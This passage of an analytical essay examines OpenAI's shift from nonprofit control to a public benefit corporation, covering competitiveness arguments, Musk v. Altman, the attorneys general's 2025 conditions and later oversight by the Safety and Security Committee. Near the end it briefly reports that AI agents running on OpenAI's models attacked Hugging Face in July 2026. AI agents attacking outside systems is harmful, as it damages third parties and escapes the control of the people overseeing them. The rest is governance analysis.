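The bottom row is close to the situation OpenAI's lawyers described, in which better-funded companies overtake it. If nonprofit control reduced OpenAI's chances to almost nothing, restructuring would be worthwhile even if it destroyed most of what made OpenAI preferable. This is the strongest case for the December plan, which is why the evidence about investors matters so much.

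But if OpenAI without nonprofit control is no better than its rivals, Vn equals Vr and the left-hand side is zero, so winning more often adds nothing, no matter how large q becomes. If Vn falls below Vr, every extra win does harm. If a rival would do better than even a nonprofit-controlled OpenAI, OpenAI would better serve its purpose by helping the rival, as the stop-and-assist commitment requires.

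The model has only one winner, whereas Altman expects many AGI companies. Vr is also fixed in the model, although OpenAI could influence its rivals without beating them. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that its pursuit of leadership could inspire other organizations to advance the mission. That pursuit could also make them hurry, which might lower all three values.

### A richer nonprofit can do more good

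OpenAI also argued that restructuring would help the nonprofit itself. In its December plan, it promised to "multiply the resources that our donors gave manyfold." In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, put the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion. In October, in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), he valued the stake at about $130 billion and announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks.

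The best version of this argument is about timing. Under the profit caps, the nonprofit's largest payoff might never have arrived. Taylor wrote that the new shares gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." Money for safety research is probably worth more before AGI than after.

Critics replied that the nonprofit had always been free to make grants. Not for Private Gain found about $10.3 million in grants in fiscal 2020 and $2.6 million in 2023, small sums for an organization with OpenAI's ambitions. The signatories also cited a 1977 California case in which the court said that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use" of a charity's assets. The test is whether the new use fits the charity's purpose, and the money for AI resilience is easier to defend on that basis than the money for curing diseases.

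Astral Codex Ten explains how the nonprofit could gain financially by giving up control. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under nonprofit control and $100 billion without it. A new company buys OpenAI and pays the nonprofit with 40 percent of its own shares. After the deal, those shares are worth $40 billion, so the nonprofit is $10 billion richer and the other shareholders have $60 billion.

Some of the extra $70 billion might come from investors valuing simpler shares more highly, which harms nobody. But some would come from their relief that a board could no longer put humanity's interests ahead of theirs. The nonprofit would be taking that part of the money as payment for giving up its purpose, and the critics' claim that no price could compensate for losing control applies most directly there.

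Owning shares also changes the nonprofit's incentives. Under the final terms, it gets more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not for Private Gain worried in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that this would encourage the nonprofit to favor speed when the public needed caution.

### Products such as ChatGPT already serve the mission

In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had "learned to think of the mission as a continuous objective" rather than as building a single system. On this view, OpenAI benefits humanity a little more each time someone uses its technology to study, work or understand an illness. Altman called ChatGPT one of the most direct ways imaginable of fulfilling the mission. More than 500 million people were using it by May 2025, and he said demand exceeded what OpenAI could supply. The company's lawyers also pointed to an AI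 tutor built with Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, and to a tool that describes images for blind people.

This reply has some support in the certificate of incorporation, which commits the nonprofit to seek to distribute its technology for the public benefit. The reply also ties competitiveness more directly to the purpose. If access is itself the benefit, every data center OpenAI can afford lets it help more people, whether or not it reaches AGI first.

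The purpose clause is about AGI, though, and a popular chatbot is weak evidence that AGI will go well for everyone. Not for Private Gain objected that if the mission were mainly to make useful AI tools, nothing would distinguish OpenAI from a conventional AI company. By its own account, OpenAI had a commercial motive for building its first product in 2020, because it needed to show investors that the technology could earn revenue before AGI.

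ChatGPT's users benefit whatever the original motive was, but the product gained its hundreds of millions of users while the nonprofit controlled the company. Wide access is a good reason to raise money for computing power, but OpenAI would need a further argument to show that it is also a reason to remove the board.

### Nothing is being converted

OpenAI's last reply is that critics misunderstood the transaction. Its May 2025 letter says that the restructuring is "not a sale or a conversion", because the nonprofit will continue to control the business. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, and it could remove them at any time for any reason. The company could not be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's consent. OpenAI's lawyers compared this with Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that develops the Firefox browser. The comparison is fair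 to the extent that charities can lawfully own businesses.

This reply applies to the revised plan, not the original. The coalition's April petition had accurately described the December plan. The lawyers' own letter says the board decided only "this month" to leave the nonprofit in charge. Obsolete called the criticism of the petition "perplexing" for that reason.

Under the revised plan, the nonprofit would control the business less directly than before, choosing the people who manage it instead of managing it itself. The lawyers acknowledged that those people would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Not for Private Gain quoted a Delaware Supreme Court opinion that describes shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form."

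The critics also argued that the power to fire directors might not be enough. If a PBC director concludes that the required balance favors profit over safety in a particular case, the nonprofit can replace that director, but the replacement has the same legal duty and may reach the same conclusion. The critics therefore wanted the PBC's certificate to put the mission first. A year later, a critic interviewed in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) still found it unclear what authority the nonprofit had.

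### Who has to show that the gain outweighs the loss?

OpenAI is right that competitiveness can matter. A nonprofit that controls an irrelevant company protects nobody, and for some values of p and q the December plan would have served the purpose. But OpenAI published no estimate of those chances, or of how much value would survive the loss of control. Reasonable people could disagree about which row of the table applies, so much depends on who has the burden of proof.

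Under *Oberly*, the critics would probably have to prove that a decision by independent directors threatened the purpose. If the restructuring changed the purpose, OpenAI would have to satisfy the cy pres test instead.

Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to find out what analyses the board had done and what alternatives it had considered. It also asked what had changed between Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 and September 2024, when the safeguards he had praised had apparently become obstacles. In its letter the following month, OpenAI said the board had been weighing a reorganization for a year, but did not compare the mission's prospects with and without nonprofit control.

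Asking OpenAI for that comparison makes practical sense because the company knows what investors said and what its own forecasts show, while outsiders have to rely on leaks and press reports. Control would also be very hard to recover after a sale, so giving it up by mistake would do more harm than a delay. OpenAI argued at length that restructuring would improve its chances of winning, but said much less about why its victory would still be worth as much to everyone else.

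## What did the courts and attorneys general decide, and what has happened since?

No court has decided whether giving up nonprofit control would have violated OpenAI's purpose. *Musk v. Altman* was decided on timing, and in 2025 the attorneys general negotiated conditions with OpenAI instead of suing to stop the restructuring.

### A donor's claim and the public's claim

Musk and the critics both wanted to stop the restructuring, but on different grounds. Musk said he had given OpenAI more than $44 million on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit. To win, he had to show that his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a contract or a charitable trust, which is property that its holder must use for a particular charitable purpose. The critics relied on the certificate of incorporation, which binds the nonprofit's directors regardless of what anyone told Musk.

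The difference affects who can sue. A donor may be able to enforce the terms of his own gift, but the public's claim belongs mainly to the attorneys general. Musk tried to bring California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, into the case, naming him as a defendant because he had not answered Musk's requests to join as a plaintiff, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

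Delaware Attorney General Jennings voluntarily told the court about her investigation in an amicus brief, Law360 reported. She said the conversion was her office's responsibility, according to the NZ Herald. Musk's side welcomed the investigation but called it late. It also argued that Delaware could not protect the plaintiffs' own interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). That last point was fair, but it also meant that Musk could win his own case without settling the public's case.

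### The March 2025 order

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction. Under the usual test, Musk had to show that he would probably win at trial, that he would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardships favored him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The judge called his chance of winning on the charitable trust claim "a toss-up."

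Musk had no gift agreement, only emails and social media posts. In September 2017 he told OpenAI's leaders to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" or go and do something on their own. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge found the emails "highly suggestive", but OpenAI had evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. Musk was also worried about competition early on, writing in February 2016 that without the best people, OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind", Google's AI company.

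The rest of the test depended on whether a trust existed. The judge wrote that if one did, preventing a breach would be in the public interest and the balance of hardships would favor Musk. She also agreed that using the public's money to convert a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm." But she thought Musk had weakened his claim of harm by joining other buyers in offering about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets in February 2025.

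This part of the order is encouraging for the critics, but it doesn't test their argument, which relies on the 2020 purpose clause about AGI. The court did not interpret that clause. To explain the public interest, the judge quoted the 2015 clause about funding AI research and sharing technology, a natural choice in a case brought by a donor who had left OpenAI in February 2018.

The judge accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Musk could sue as a donor. She rejected his separate claim of self-dealing because California law lets only certain people bring such a claim, such as the attorney general or a current director. She then offered an early trial on the charitable trust claim, citing the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred."

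### Why the judge accepted one amicus brief and refused another

Encode asked to file an amicus brief while the judge was considering the injunction, a decision that already required her to consider the public interest. In its motion, Encode cited one of her earlier decisions on judges' broad discretion to admit amicus briefs and argued that such briefs are especially useful when a case affects people who are not parties to it. Musk's side consented, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. The judge accepted the brief, but her order does not discuss Encode's theory that control over AGI is a charitable asset.

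The former employees submitted their brief in April 2025, after the judge had ruled on the injunction. By then she was considering motions to dismiss, where the question is whether a plaintiff's claims are legally sufficient if the alleged facts are true. She refused the brief because it contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. Its account of what Altman had told staff was new evidence, which does not belong at that stage. Her refusal is therefore little indication of whether the former employees were right.

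### The verdict of May 2026

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were unconditional. They also said that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). The jury heard the competitiveness argument both from the lawyers and through Altman's testimony about raising capital.

The jury never had to weigh the "purpose, not product" argument. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors agreed unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit was three years (Fortune, 2026), and Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, more than five years after OpenAI created its capped-profit company.

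The jury was only advisory, so the final decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely." Jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They also did not consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival.

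Musk dismissed the outcome as "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. If Musk won an appeal on timing, his claim as a donor would be revived, but a court could still decide it without interpreting the clause about AGI.

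### The May 2025 reversal

A year before the verdict, OpenAI abandoned the plan that the critics attacked, announcing on May 5, 2025, that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both had an interest in taking credit, but they also had the clearest power to sue.

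A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) said it was unclear how much had changed. OpenAI had said only that the nonprofit would be a "large shareholder" with some form of control, and press reports suggested the nonprofit might not be able to fire the PBC's directors. Under the old structure, the nonprofit owned a management company that ran the business, which gave it far more power than a shareholder has by electing directors.

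The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's board, so they can reach the business only through the board's powers over it. The public could not count on shareholders to enforce the company's public benefit instead. In more than a decade of Delaware's public benefit corporation law, no reported case showed shareholders doing so at any company.

Not For Private Gain called for a PBC certificate that put the mission first. It also asked the attorneys general to give the nonprofit enough power to enforce that duty, or to require another enforcement system at least as independent as their own.

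### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection. Critics count 20 concessions in these restructuring agreements. The most important concession partly grants the critics' request for a certificate that puts the mission first. It requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

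In the earlier example, a safety team wants three more months while a rival prepares to launch. If the directors treat the delay as a safety issue, they can no longer count shareholders' losses as a reason in itself. They can still consider the rival if they believe that falling behind would make AGI more dangerous. Competitiveness is then a means to the mission, which is the role the critics' letter gave it.

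Other terms in the California Department of Justice memorandum support this rule:

- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety decisions, remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the PBC, but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.
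- The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and must publish the Charter as its principles for carrying out that mission.
- The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or give other shareholders a vote in electing directors.

The six safeguards in the critics' April letter fared as follows:

| Safeguard | After October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The charitable purpose comes before profit | Only on safety and security |
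| The attorneys general can enforce leaders' duty to the purpose | Yes for the nonprofit's directors, who now control less of the business |
| The nonprofit owns profits above the caps | Lost, in exchange for shares and a right to more |
| Independent directors hold a majority | Yes, though the PBC's board decides who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes, through the Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |

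The two losses matter most if OpenAI builds AGI. Microsoft's license used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to commercialize it. According to Not for Private Gain, the license no longer excludes AGI. The nonprofit has also given up its claim to all profits above the caps. The critics could not calculate how much the public lost as a result because OpenAI had not fully disclosed the old caps or the terms on which the nonprofit will receive more shares.

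The rule's effect also depends heavily on what counts as a safety and security issue. The rule covers everything the SSC does, but the main description of the SSC's powers is in an unpublished board resolution from September 2024. Critics regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. For those decisions, the PBC's directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests in the usual way.

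The attorneys general did not find that the restructuring served OpenAI's purpose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, on condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate, and reserved all his office's rights. He told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. OpenAI's promises are still enforceable. Disputes under California's memorandum go to a state court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

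In November 2025, Not for Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December plan, but said that OpenAI's restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission." Both judgments are reasonable, because the first compares the result with that plan and the second compares it with the structure OpenAI already had.

### Owning shares and appointing directors

When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit owned about 26 percent of the PBC. It controls the PBC through a separate class of shares, called Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Its control therefore depends on keeping the Class N shares, not on the size of its ownership stake.

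The nonprofit's ordinary shares provide some protection. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against a removal, the removal needs support from about 90 percent of the remaining shares.

That protection weakens as OpenAI issues new shares. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the nonprofit's stake fell to about 22 percent if all of that money paid for new shares. In that case, the share of other shareholders' votes needed to remove a director fell to about 86 percent.

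### How the nonprofit has used its powers

When the attorneys general announced the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory." He saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That claim overlooks the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, although his quick return did little to show that the board was in charge.

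Better evidence of oversight came out at Musk's trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said there had been no pushback. This is evidence that the committee can slow the business down, but the public doesn't know when it asked for the delays, how long they lasted or what worried it. The SSC had the same power before October 2025, so one or both requests may have come before the restructuring.

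The overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem. In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, were also directors of the PBC. If the nonprofit wanted to replace the PBC's board for neglecting the mission, nine of the ten people voting would be judging their own conduct. The restructuring agreements require annual training for these directors on their duties to each board, but the PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

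The critics also counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers. The PBC could still meet a narrow test of independence because Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI.

Not For Private Gain also doubted that the SSC had enough staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization."

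Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so his words may not reflect his whole view of the nonprofit, but he left out the job the attorneys general worked hardest to protect. The nonprofit could probably get more help if it wanted to. Under California's memorandum, the PBC must supply, without charge, the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final say in a disagreement.

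After AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said the SSC would oversee the investigation. The critics could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs. In August OpenAI paused a significant amount of work on its Astra models until it could meet stricter security requirements. The pause suggests that the company will sometimes delay work for safety, but it isn't evidence that the nonprofit made the decision.

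In their September review, the critics rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. They judged it compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight. They called it "potentially noncompliant" with three: the mission-only rule, the duty to support the nonprofit and the independence of the PBC's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The critics did not allege a definite breach of any commitment, and there was too little evidence to judge many of them.

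### Unfinished business

Two commitments had a first deadline around late October 2026. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and it had not published one by early September. The critics wanted the first report to explain how the SSC had used its powers and how OpenAI had prepared for the stop-and-assist commitment.

The nonprofit also had a year to ensure that a second director, besides Kolter, served only on its board. It had not named one when the critics published their review. Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board a few days later, on September 9. Under Delaware's version of the commitment, he could be the second director if he stays off the PBC's board. California's version is stricter if read literally, because it requires a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

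OpenAI's planned share offering will put more pressure on the arrangement. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially to go public, and in August its finance chief told employees it would be public in 2027 or sooner. Going public would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the PBC would need the nonprofit's written approval to let new shareholders elect directors. The nonprofit would also have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to any loss of its sole right to appoint directors. But the same people would be making that decision for both the nonprofit and the PBC. The critics have asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the offering.

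The attorneys general have acted themselves rather than leaving enforcement to the nonprofit. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face attack, and by mid-November California had sued both the PBC and the nonprofit over the attack.
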